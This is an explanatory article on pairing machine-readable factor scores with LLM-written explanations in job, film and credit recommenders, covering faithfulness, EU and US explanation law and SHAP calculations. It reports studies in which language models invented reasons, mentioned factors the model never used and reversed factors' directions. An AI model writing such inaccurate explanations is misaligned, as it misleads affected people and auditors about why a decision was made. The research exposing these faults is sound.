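# Explaining AI recommendations with factor scores and text: how to build both layers and check that they agree

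## What the two layers are and what it means for them to agree

A recommendation system ranks options for a person, such as jobs for a job seeker, films for a viewer or candidates for a recruiter. Credit-scoring systems do something similar when they rate loan applicants. Some of these systems now attach two explanations to each result. One is a machine-readable record of numbers and references that software can store, sort and recompute. The other is a short text, usually written by a large language model and often restricted to facts in the record. The idea of combining explanations for different readers in one object predates today's language models. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (2019) described an "explanation object" with a traceability layer, tied to the model's internal states, and a justification layer linked to it. In *Accurate Ensembles,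 Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a similar "dual-layer" credit system, with generated prose based on an underlying layer of numbers.

Suppose a job site recommends a post as a hospital data analyst to a job seeker. The record for that recommendation might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Factor | Factor score | Average posting | Weight | Contribution | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
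| Skill match | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.12 | SQL, Python, Tableau, statistics (CV-118, JOB-402) |
| Experience | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | +0.09 | Six years in similar work (CV-118, JOB-402) |
| Location | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.06 | Prefers remote; post is on site (PREF-031, JOB-402) |
| Salary | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.00 | Offer a little below request (PREF-031, JOB-402) |
| Total | 0.72 | 0.57 | 1.00 | +0.15 | |

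The text for the same recommendation might read:

> This post is a strong match, mainly because you have four of the five skills it requires: SQL, Python, Tableau and statistics. It is on site, though, and you asked for remote work, which lowers the score.

A *factor* is one named consideration in the recommendation, such as location. The *factor score* is the number this job receives on that factor, usually between 0 and 1. Skill match is 0.80 because the job seeker has four of the five required skills. The *weight* is how much the factor counts in the total. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives 0.32 + 0.27 + 0.06 + 0.07 = 0.72.

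A *contribution* is how much one factor raises or lowers a result relative to a stated comparison. The comparison here is the average posting in the same search, so location contributes 0.20 × (0.30 − 0.60) = −0.06. Against a comparison of zero, location contributes 0.20 × 0.30 = +0.06, and no factor can count against a job. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses this product of feature and weight as the standard for explaining a linear regression. Both calculations are correct, but telling the job seeker that location "lowers the score" is right only when the comparison is the average posting. A record that omits the comparison therefore doesn't show whether a factor raised or lowered the score.

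A *matched capability* is a skill, certificate or other ability that the job requires and that appears in the candidate's data. There are four here. A *record identifier*, such as CV-118, is a stable reference to the stored entry that supports a fact. An auditor can use it to find the entry, but the entry itself may be wrong. A *verified fact* is a statement that has been checked against a named source by a stated procedure, for instance by confirming a certificate with the body that issued it.

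### What each layer can do

A single match percentage can order a list, but it doesn't show a recruiter whether a candidate ranks low because of a skill gap, the wrong seniority or a missing certificate, as Chekin, Malyugin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals*. Their recruitment system, which is in commercial use, gives eight named values instead. Separate values also help engineers find weaknesses that would be hard to locate with one fused score. Recruiters' recorded judgements agreed with the deployed model on 888 of 927 values (they had seen the model's value first, which favours agreement), but on only 86 of 120 for seniority.

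A reader can also recalculate the total from a record, but not from the two sentences. For example, a job seeker who stops caring about location can set its weight to zero and rescale the remaining weights to add up to one, which raises the total from 0.72 to 0.825.

The sentences add meaning. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), which describes a deployed system for finding bank accounts that criminals use to move money, reports that analysts found charts of raw values slow to read because they had to know the model's feature definitions. A phrase about a sudden spike in inflows replaced the variable name "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum" and the +0.34 beside it, and analysts said they reached a first hypothesis sooner. Lay readers respond similarly. In one comparison in *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning* (2026), 80.3% of respondents agreed that a data story was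 coherent, against 66.0% for a chart of the numbers. Neither finding shows that the sentences are accurate, since a wrong sentence can also be quick to read and coherent.

The text also has to leave out some factors. The two sentences about the hospital post can omit salary because it contributed nothing, but they should not omit location, which did contribute.

### Two links

An explanation can fail in two places between the recommendation and the reader. *Faithfulness to the decision* is agreement between the scores and what actually produced the recommendation. *Faithfulness to the scores* is agreement between the text and the recorded scores. Writers often use "faithful" for either, and the difference is easy to miss. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use it for the decision, defining faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the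 model's true reasoning process. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses it for the scores. Its automatic checker extracts each factor's rank, direction and value from a text, compares them with a table of scores and, if nothing differs, labels the text "100% faithful to the SHAP table". (SHAP is a method for estimating contributions from outside a model.) Because the checker compares the text only with the table, the text would pass even if the table described the wrong model.

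When a system ranks by a weighted sum, the factor scores and weights are the ranking formula, so they can explain why one item ranks above another, but not why an item is missing from the list. Ranking is rarely the whole decision. In the job-matching system *JobMatchAI* (Vyas, Chakraborty and Gupta, 2026), three search methods first retrieve postings, and filters then remove those that fail fixed requirements on visa sponsorship, degrees or certificates. Only the remaining postings receive factor scores. Chekin and colleagues' system likewise picks about 150 candidates per vacancy by the overall similarity of the two documents, with filters for location and recency, before it computes any of its eight values.

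Jacovi and Goldberg warn more generally that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody has checked it. Chekin and colleagues use a model to predict the named values in their system, and they ask users not to read these values as objective assessments of ability.

The text can be written without using the scores at all. *LANTERN* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes LinkedIn's system for rating how well a member fits a job, which uses two separate models. A small model produces the label (low, medium or high) that appears beside the job, and a larger one writes the reasons if the member asks for them. Using a small model for the label saves computation because the label receives 30 times as many requests as the text. Both models read the same profile and job description, but the label is only an optional input to the writing model, and the paper identifies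 consistency between the two outputs as a challenge.

Their writing model learned by imitating explanations from a larger model. Jacovi and Goldberg had discussed a similar arrangement, in which a separate generator is trained on written explanations. They concluded that it favours *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Consumer recommendation has a similar problem. In *FIRE*, Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) examined systems that learn to explain hotels and films by imitating customer reviews. One typical output, "the pool is nice", may well be a guest's opinion, but it doesn't explain why the system chose this hotel for this traveller.

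### True, faithful, complete, plausible

The hospital post shows that a statement can have one of these properties without the others. "You hold a current first-aid certificate" may be true of the job seeker, but no factor in the table uses it, so it is irrelevant to the score. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reports the same fault in texts written for students whom a model had predicted to fail. The data included each student's health, but the predictive model did not use it, and the instructions to the language models said so. Even so, when a student was labelled as having bad health, the share of gpt-4o-mini's texts that mentioned health rose from 2% to 44%.

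The sentence "Your skills are the main reason this post heads your list" is faithful to the scores, because skill match has the largest contribution. But it is wrong about the decision if the employer paid for the top position. Pratama and Tseng report a subtler case from credit, in which an applicant's past defaults had almost no importance in their model, ranking sixteenth of seventeen inputs. The model relied heavily on the loan grade, an internal rating that already reflects those defaults. A text written from these figures would leave the defaults out, and Pratama and Tseng conclude that such a notice may be "accurate about the model and still misleading about the decision". Comparing the text with the record could not reveal the omission.

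"Your steady career growth makes you a natural fit" sounds plausible, but the record has no factor for career growth, and the job seeker may have spent the past six years in one role. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that language models invented reasons in this way when a student was predicted to fail but the leading factors all pointed towards passing. One text for students who had never failed a class included "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in legal settings. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

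Completeness, or *coverage*, is whether the text mentions the factors that mattered most. If the text about the hospital post dropped its second sentence, the rest would still agree with the record, but the job seeker would be misinformed. A text can also mention the leading factors but get their direction wrong. In Van den Bulck and colleagues' tests, gpt-4o-mini mentioned 97.0% of the three leading factors but gave the right direction for only 71.2% of them. A *sign inversion* is a report that a factor helped when the record shows that it hurt, or the reverse.

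### How errors in the two links combine

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the process behind it loses something. So it makes sense to put numbers on both links. Suppose the scores give the right direction for a factor 90% of the time, the text copies that direction correctly 95% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. Both steps succeed in 85.5% of cases (0.90 × 0.95). In another 0.5% (0.10 × 0.05), the scores have the direction wrong and the text reverses it, so the errors cancel. The text therefore gives the factor's true direction in the decision 86% of the time.

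An auditor who compares only the text and the record would report 95%. Perfect copying would raise the true figure from 86% to 90%, and raising it further would require better scores. The 90% is also much harder to measure than the 95%. Mismatches between a text and a table are easy to count, but nobody can observe a complex model's reasoning directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions from these tests can vary across tasks and models.

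The 86% figure assumes that the two kinds of error are independent, which is probably false. With the same error rates, the text could be right anywhere from 85% of the time, if the errors never coincide, to 95%, if every miscopied direction falls on a score that was already wrong. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that copying errors cluster where a score contradicts common expectation. In a data set on employees, having one to five years of experience counted in the person's favour in every instance, but gpt-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. If surprising scores are also the ones most likely to be wrong, some of these reversals will happen to be correct, and the figure will rise above 86%. If the surprising scores are right, it will fall towards 85%. The study used the scores as its standard of correctness, so it cannot show which of these is the case.

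Pratama and Tseng state as a rule that a text cannot be more faithful than the scores it summarises. A text can break this rule by luck if it reverses a wrong score, but designers cannot make use of this because the text and the record do not show whether a reversal is lucky or harmful.

### The promise

Vyas and colleagues make the boldest claim for separating the layers. Their language model receives finished factor scores and supporting entries from a database of skills, but not the original documents, so, they write, it "can explain a ranking but cannot hallucinate a high one". It cannot hallucinate a high ranking because the ranking is set before the model writes anything, and its text cannot move a job up the list. But explaining the ranking requires both links to hold, and fixing the scores in advance doesn't guarantee either of them.

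JobMatchAI's sample text calls a role a strong match "primarily due to verified expertise in Python and React". In JobMatchAI, a "verified skill match" exists when the database connects the candidate and the job to the same skill. Software extracts the candidate's skills from an uploaded résumé and displays them for the candidate to check. Someone who lists React without ever having used it could therefore be described as having "verified expertise" in it, and the description would still agree with the record on every point.

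## Who needs which explanation, and what the law requires

Designing an explanation starts with identifying its readers and the question each one must be able to answer. For example, a candidate who reads the phrase "verified expertise in Python and React" would want to know whether the claim is right and whether it helped them, while a recruiter would want to know how far to trust it.

*The person affected* needs to know why they got the result, whether the data behind it are correct and what would have changed it. *The operator*, such as a recruiter or loan officer, needs to see where the evidence is weak to decide whether to follow the recommendation in each case. *The auditor* needs to establish whether the stated reasons produced the result. *Another program*, such as software that filters applicants by skill match, needs a value with a fixed name and scale rather than a sentence.

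The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes two of these readers in its guidance *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*. Explanation tools should help "implementers" exercise better judgement, and they should give affected people accounts that are "plausible, accurate, and easily understandable". If a tool only approximates an opaque model, the organisation should tell both groups that the tool's explanation is incomplete.

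Some legal rules require the operative reason, meaning the one that actually produced the decision. An explanation satisfies such a rule only if it is faithful to the decision. A weaker rule would accept any reason that the reader can understand.

### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

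A mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Austrian court handling the case saw clear signs that this information was incorrect, because it showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. An explanation could therefore have matched the score in her letter exactly but described a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

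The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied", which means the explanation must give the reasons that produced the result. If the national court confirmed that the two results differed, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference.

The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. The system's owner must meet this requirement however complex the system is. The machine-readable record alone would therefore probably fall short, but a short text could be enough if it accurately describes the calculation that decided the case.

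The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is easy to calculate for a weighted sum. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example used the same factors and weights to rank applicants and shortlisted everyone above 0.75. The job seeker's total is 0.72. Having the fifth required skill would raise her skill match from 0.80 to 1.00 and her total to 0.80, so the hospital could tell her in the text that this skill would have put her on the shortlist. But that statement would be false if the hospital also required a certificate she didn't have.

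An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive much more:

- the personal data used for each factor;
- the formula;
- the value she received on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value;
- other scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

The Court of Justice did not adopt this list as the standard, so a person can have a right to a true explanation without receiving everything needed to test it.

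A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the allegedly protected material to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court found that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Designers therefore need to keep a complete record, even if the person affected will only ever see the text.

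The duty may also fall on companies that sell scores, not only on their customers. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises an earlier ruling, *SCHUFA*, under which a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. By the same reasoning, a match score could count as an automated decision even if a recruiter formally rejects the candidate. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, which are still under negotiation according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

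### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act mainly adds protection where a human makes the decision with the help of an AI system. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must provide them. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

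Van den Bulck and colleagues point out that the high-risk list includes credit scoring, education and employment, but not ordinary film and shopping recommendations. Even in employment, a job site that only suggests a post to someone probably hasn't made the required kind of decision, but a hospital that rejects their application for it has.

Article 86 does not contain the words "actually applied", but a text that gave the wrong main elements could hardly explain the decision. Factor scores alone can't fully explain it either. If a recruiter overruled the ranking, or rejected an applicant after a poor interview, that fact belongs in the explanation. The text layer can therefore satisfy Article 86 only if it draws on a record of the human's part in the decision as well as the system's.

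On the plain wording of the law, Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems. For systems on the Annex III list, it moved the start date of those sections from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the new timetable doesn't mention it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, explains that provisions the amendment did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same date for the Act's general application.

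A deployer could dispute that conclusion on two grounds. First, the provisions that classify systems as high-risk are also postponed, so arguably no system on the list is legally high-risk yet. Second, the amended Article 111 exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the Chapter III date, unless the design changes significantly after it. (Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.) A private employer could therefore buy a hiring system in 2026, leave its design unchanged and argue that Article 86 never applies to it. Relying on that argument when designing a system would be unwise, because a significant redesign would end the exemption and the GDPR may require an explanation anyway.

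The Act's duties towards operators and auditors take effect later. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including design requirements entered into force* (2026) lists Articles 12, 13(1) and 14 among those with a grace period. Article 12 requires automatic logs, Article 13(1) requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output, and Article 14 requires effective human oversight. Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, is also postponed. The logs are part of the record. An operator needs both layers, the text for a quick reading and the scores for a case that looks wrong.

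The Omnibus also rewrote Article 77, which concerns public bodies that protect fundamental rights. These bodies may request documentation kept under the Act "in accessible language and machine-readable format", which is close to a request for both text and factor scores.

### Recommendations on online platforms

Consumer recommendation falls mainly under Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services. The article applies to online platforms, which store and publish material for their users, with exemptions for small companies. A platform's terms and conditions must explain the main parameters of its recommender system in plain language, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. They must also describe any options users have to change those parameters.

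This duty covers the system as a whole but not individual results. Article 27 would require a job board to disclose that skill match matters most, but not to tell a job seeker that location lowered one post's score by 0.06. A general text can satisfy the rule, and the weights in the record are a starting point for writing it. The text must describe the parameters the platform actually uses. If employers can pay for a higher position and payment strongly affects the order, the text must mention payment.

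Weights alone can be misleading about relative importance. If every posting in a search scored 0.90 on experience, its weight of 0.30 would add 0.27 to each total and leave the order of the list unchanged. A platform that called experience its second most important criterion would describe its formula correctly but explain users' results poorly.

### Principal reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant a statement of the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain one. Citing internal policy or a failure to reach the passing score isn't enough.

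Lenders commonly meet this duty with *reason codes*, which are standard labels for factors that counted against an applicant, such as "length of employment". The scoring software returns the code, and the lender prints the matching phrase in the notice. This is a simple form of the two layers, with fixed phrases where a newer system would use a language model. The software can only return reasons on its list, but a listed phrase may be too vague for the case.

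The official commentary on Regulation B requires the stated reasons to accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and the lender may not omit a principal reason. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, and must disclose a reason such as the age of a car even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. The commentary also notes that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. CK's right under the GDPR is more demanding on intelligibility, because the explanation she receives must be understandable as well as true.

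The commentary also allows more than one way to select the reasons. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. In an invented example, an applicant gets 40 points for payment history and 30 for debt relative to income. People who only just passed average 45 and 42, so debt is the larger shortfall (12 points versus 5). All applicants average 60 and 45, so by that comparison payment history is the larger shortfall (20 points versus 15). As with contributions, the record has to state which comparison the lender used. Neither method shows what is inside a composite factor, such as the loan grade that concealed past defaults in Pratama and Tseng's credit model.

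The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed complex models in two circulars. In 2022, it rejected the defence that a model is too complicated for the lender to identify the reasons for a decision. It also warned that methods which explain a model from outside only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. The 2023 circular covered the use of standard phrases to state reasons. For example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough if an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession.

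Lenders should confirm that these circulars still stand before relying on them, because the bureau has been withdrawing guidance. In 2025 it rescinded its 2024 guidance on algorithmic hiring scores, according to the technology-jobs site Built In. Even if both circulars were withdrawn, lenders would still have to give specific principal reasons, because Regulation B itself requires them.

### Match scores as consumer reports

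Job applicants in the US have no general counterpart to that duty, but a pending case could give them a different kind of access. On 20 January 2026, two rejected applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose software many large employers use to rank candidates. In their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, they allege that the company collects sensitive and often inaccurate information about applicants and uses hidden AI to score them from 0 to 5. They also argue that employers discard low-ranked applicants before any human looks at them and that applicants cannot dispute a score, according to The Independent's *Job hunters sue AI hiring firm for ranking them without their knowledge*.

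The case concerns the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law best known for its rules on credit files and background checks. The plaintiffs contend that the scores and the profiles behind them are undisclosed consumer reports, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). Eightfold replies that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

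The case has since moved from a California state court to a federal court, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Eightfold's motion to dismiss has been ready for decision since 9 July 2026. The judge cancelled an August hearing to decide the motion from the written filings, and had not ruled when Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late* appeared, so the court has made no finding on whether match scores are consumer reports.

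If they are consumer reports, employers as well as Eightfold would have duties. An employer that uses a consumer report must notify the applicant and get permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, it must also provide a copy and a chance to respond. Mondaq notes that these duties would apply when an applicant is automatically rejected, a point at which most employers currently send no notice. A ruling for the plaintiffs would also mean that employers had these duties all along, including toward applicants they have already rejected.

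A copy of the report resembles the record more than the text explanation. The Act would let an applicant see and correct the information held about her, but it would not require the employer to explain why a score of 3.1 wasn't enough. A fluent summary could not replace the copy. The employer also cannot supply a score that its vendor refuses to release.

In May 2026, Colorado repealed its broad AI Act before it took effect and replaced it with narrower requirements for automated tools used in "consequential decisions" (National Law Review, *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, 2026). The state opened formal rulemaking in August.

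| Reader | Question | Layer | Legal source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person subject to an automated decision (EU) | How did the system use my data, and what would have changed the result? | Text, backed by a record that a court can inspect | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h); *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* |
| Person subject to a human decision based on a high-risk system (EU) | What part did the system play, and what decided the case? | Text, drawing on a record of both the system's and the human's part | AI Act, Article 86 |
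| Platform user (EU) | Which criteria matter most, and can I change them? | General text based on the system's parameters | Digital Services Act, Article 27 |
| Person refused credit (US) | Which factors counted most against me? | Reason codes from the record, printed as text | Regulation B |
| Job applicant with a match score (US) | What does the report about me contain, and is it right? | Record, in readable form | Fair Credit Reporting Act, if courts treat scores as consumer reports |
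| Operator | Should I follow the recommendation in this case? | Both | AI Act, Articles 13(1) and 14, from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| Auditor | Did the stated reasons produce the result? | Record, plus the text as shown | GDPR, Article 58(1)(e); AI Act, Article 12, from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| Another program | Which value applies, and on what scale? | Record | No direct duty in these laws |

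## Choosing and computing the factor scores

Several of these laws require the reasons that actually produced a result, so a designer has to decide where the factor scores will come from before anyone writes a text about them. There are three main sources. A system can rank by an *open formula*, a known rule that turns factor scores into a total. Some more complicated models calculate intermediate values that people can interpret, and the record can store those. If a model offers neither, an analyst can estimate each factor's contribution from outside by changing the inputs and measuring how the output responds. Such an estimate is an *attribution*. (A language model can also supply scores directly, but the numbers it reports need not be the ones behind its recommendation.)

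### An open formula

JobMatchAI, the job-matching system built by Vyas and colleagues, multiplies six factor scores by their weights and adds up the results:

total = sum of (weight × factor score)

| Factor | Default weight | How the system computes the factor score |
|---|---|---|
| Skill match | 0.35 | Overlap between the two lists of skills, plus a bonus for related skills |
| Experience | 0.25 | Penalty for the distance between the candidate's level and the job's |
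| Location | 0.15 | Tiers: exact match, same state, remote |
| Salary | 0.10 | Ratio of the candidate's expectation to the midpoint of the pay range |
| Semantic similarity | 0.10 | Closeness in meaning of the two documents |
| Company fit | 0.05 | Match with preferred industry and company size |

Users can change the weights with sliders, and the system then re-sorts the list.

The record needs each factor's definition as well as its value, because factors with the same name can be computed differently. JobMatchAI measures skill overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of skills on both the job's list and the candidate's, divided by the number on either list. Suppose a job requires five skills and a candidate has four of them. If she lists no other skills, the index is 4/5, or 0.80. If she lists six more, it falls to 4/11, or about 0.36, before any bonus for related skills. The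 hospital example used the share of required skills instead, which would stay at 0.80. "You have four of the five required skills" is true in both cases, but it doesn't explain a score of 0.36.

The inputs to a formula can also be poor. In a test on 45 résumés, 94% of the skills that JobMatchAI's software extracted were correct, but it found only 12% of the skills the résumés contained. A candidate could get a low skill match because the software missed most of her skills, and recalculating the total would not reveal this. Vyas and colleagues had chosen a cautious setting because they feared that wrongly extracted skills would distort the search. A looser setting found about half the skills and extracted more false ones, but their measure of ranking quality rose from 0.791 to 0.817.

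Five of the six factor scores follow rules that a person can apply by hand. The sixth, semantic similarity, uses a neural network to turn each document into 384 numbers, and the system calculates how closely the two sets of numbers point in the same direction. Anyone with the network can reproduce a score of 0.70, but the score doesn't show which phrases led to it. This factor can add at most 0.10 to a job's total, but much smaller differences can decide which job ranks first.

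### Why job A comes first

In the following invented example, two jobs have almost the same total under the default weights. The first three columns of numbers are factor scores, and the last three are the weighted scores.

| Factor | Job A | Job B | Average job | A's weighted score | A minus B | A minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill match | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0 | +0.035 |
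| Experience | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.15 | −0.075 | +0.025 |
| Location | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.15 | +0.12 | +0.09 |
| Salary | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0 | +0.01 |
| Company fit | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.72 | 0.715 | 0.56 | 0.72 | +0.005 | +0.16 |

Job A ranks above job B because of location, which adds 0.12 to A's lead, while experience takes away 0.075 and salary 0.04. The job seeker's skills have the largest weighted score, but they match both jobs equally well, so they add nothing to the lead. An explanation based on the largest weighted score would therefore wrongly give skills as the main reason. Location is also the largest factor when job A is compared with the average job, accounting for 0.09 of the 0.16 difference.

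Picking the largest weighted score would also give most good matches the same explanation. Experience can add at most 0.25, so skill match will be the largest item for any job with a skill score above about 0.71. Comparing each job with the average job instead shows that A's main strength is location and B's is experience (+0.10), which is more useful to someone choosing between them.

Here too, the record must state what the job is compared with. The answer to "Why did you recommend this job?" compares it with the average job, while the answer to "Why is it above that one?" compares it with the other job. The record should also store the average, because it depends on the search. If the job seeker limits her search to nearby posts and the average location score rises to 0.90, location's contribution to job A falls from 0.09 to 0.015, although the job has not changed.

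In the example, job A leads job B by only 0.005, and lowering the weight of location from 0.15 to 0.14 would put B first. A text that called A clearly the better match would overstate this difference.

### Values from inside a model

*From latent factors to language* (Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues, 2025) uses a film recommender whose internal values people can read. From a table of ratings, the model learns several "user types" and predicts how each type would rate every film from 1 to 5. It describes each viewer as a mixture of types, with shares that add up to one. The viewer's predicted rating is the average of the types' ratings, weighted by those shares. For example, if a viewer is 60% type 1, 30% type 2 and 10% type 3, and those types would give a film 4.8, 3.5 and 2.0, the predicted rating is 0.6 × 4.8 + 0.3 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 4.13.

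This arithmetic is as easy to check as JobMatchAI's, but the types have no names. Manderlier and colleagues had a language model describe each type in at most 100 words, based on the type's predicted ratings. If a description is wrong, an explanation that relies on it will be wrong even if every number in the record is right.

Manderlier and colleagues also tried explanations that refer to films the viewer had already rated highly. These are easy to understand, but the researchers consider them unfaithful because the model does not directly use those films when it predicts a rating.

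The predicted rating also doesn't fully determine what viewers see. To add variety, the system draws three films at random from a pool of up to 20 with predicted ratings of at least 4, with better odds for higher-rated films. The draw raised the number of different films recommended from 56 to 95 out of 100. A faithful record for this system has to mention the draw, because chance partly determines which films in the pool appear.

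Readable values may also cover only part of a calculation. *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention* (Leng, Liu and Ruiz, 2026) describes a restaurant recommender with readable weights for related users and businesses. Nonlinear steps follow those weights, so a large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect on the predicted rating.

### SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, applies a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who cooperate. The factors take the place of the players. The payout is the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. In its simplest form, the calculation goes as follows:

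1. Run the model on a set of background cases, such as other jobs, and average the outputs. This average is the *base value*.
2. Put the factors in some order. Give the first factor its actual value, let the others vary as they do in the background cases, and average the outputs again. Credit the change to the first factor.
3. Do the same with the second factor, and continue until every factor has its actual value.
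4. Repeat this for the other possible orders and average the credits each factor received.

The order in which factors are fixed matters when they interact. Suppose an opaque job-matching model has a base value of 0.50. Fixing skill match alone raises the average output to 0.60, fixing location alone leaves it at 0.50, and fixing both raises it to 0.80. If skill is fixed first, its score is 0.10 and location's is 0.20. If location is fixed first, its score is 0 and skill's is 0.30. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.20 for skill and 0.10 for location, which add up to the full difference of 0.30.

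Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only way to divide an output into a sum that meets three conditions. The parts must add up to the output, a missing factor must receive nothing, and a factor's share must not fall if the model changes so that the factor adds more. Computing time grows quickly with the number of factors, and six factors already have 720 possible orders. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) puts the practical limit for an exact calculation at about ten factors. With more than that, software estimates the scores from a sample of combinations.

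For a weighted sum, none of this is necessary. When location receives its actual value, its part of the sum changes from weight × average to weight × actual score. If the factors are independent, knowing the location says nothing about the others, so no other part of the sum changes. The credit is therefore the same in every order, and averaging leaves it as it was:

contribution = weight × (factor score − average factor score)

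For job A, location's contribution is 0.15 × (1.00 − 0.40) = 0.09. The last column of the table above therefore already lists the SHAP values. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) extends the result to linear models with several outputs. The base value here is the average job's total, 0.56, as in Aas and colleagues' formula. Lundberg and Lee give the model's constant term as the base value instead. That constant is zero for JobMatchAI, so the base value and contributions would add up to 0.16 rather than 0.72.

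### When factors are correlated

Factors in real data are rarely independent. Senior posts usually pay more, for example, so experience and salary scores may rise and fall together. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways to handle this dependence.

The *interventional* version of SHAP fills in the unknown factors from background cases, ignoring the known ones, so the formula above holds for any linear model. The *observational* version fills them in with values that usually accompany the known ones. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that the formula requires independent factors for this version.

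Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃. In the case they explain, each input is 1, and each input's average is 0. If the inputs are independent, the observational and interventional versions both give credits of 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8, their observational credits become 2.4 and 2.6, while the interventional credits don't change.

The observational version can give credit to something the model never uses. Chen and colleagues trained a model on data from 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not an input, but it still received credit in the observational version because it is correlated with the inputs. Chen and colleagues point out that this can help an investigator find out whether a model relies indirectly on a sensitive characteristic that its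 designers left out. However, if these scores were used to list the reasons for an individual decision, the list would include a factor that the model did not consider.

The interventional version is the better choice for the factor scores in a record, because they are supposed to describe what the system did with its inputs. Chen and colleagues recommend it for explaining loan refusals. Aas and colleagues instead treat the observational values as the true ones, and warn that assuming independence can produce "very wrong explanations", even for a linear model. They have a point about unrealistic cases, because the interventional version may run the model on a junior post with a director's salary, and the output may mean little.

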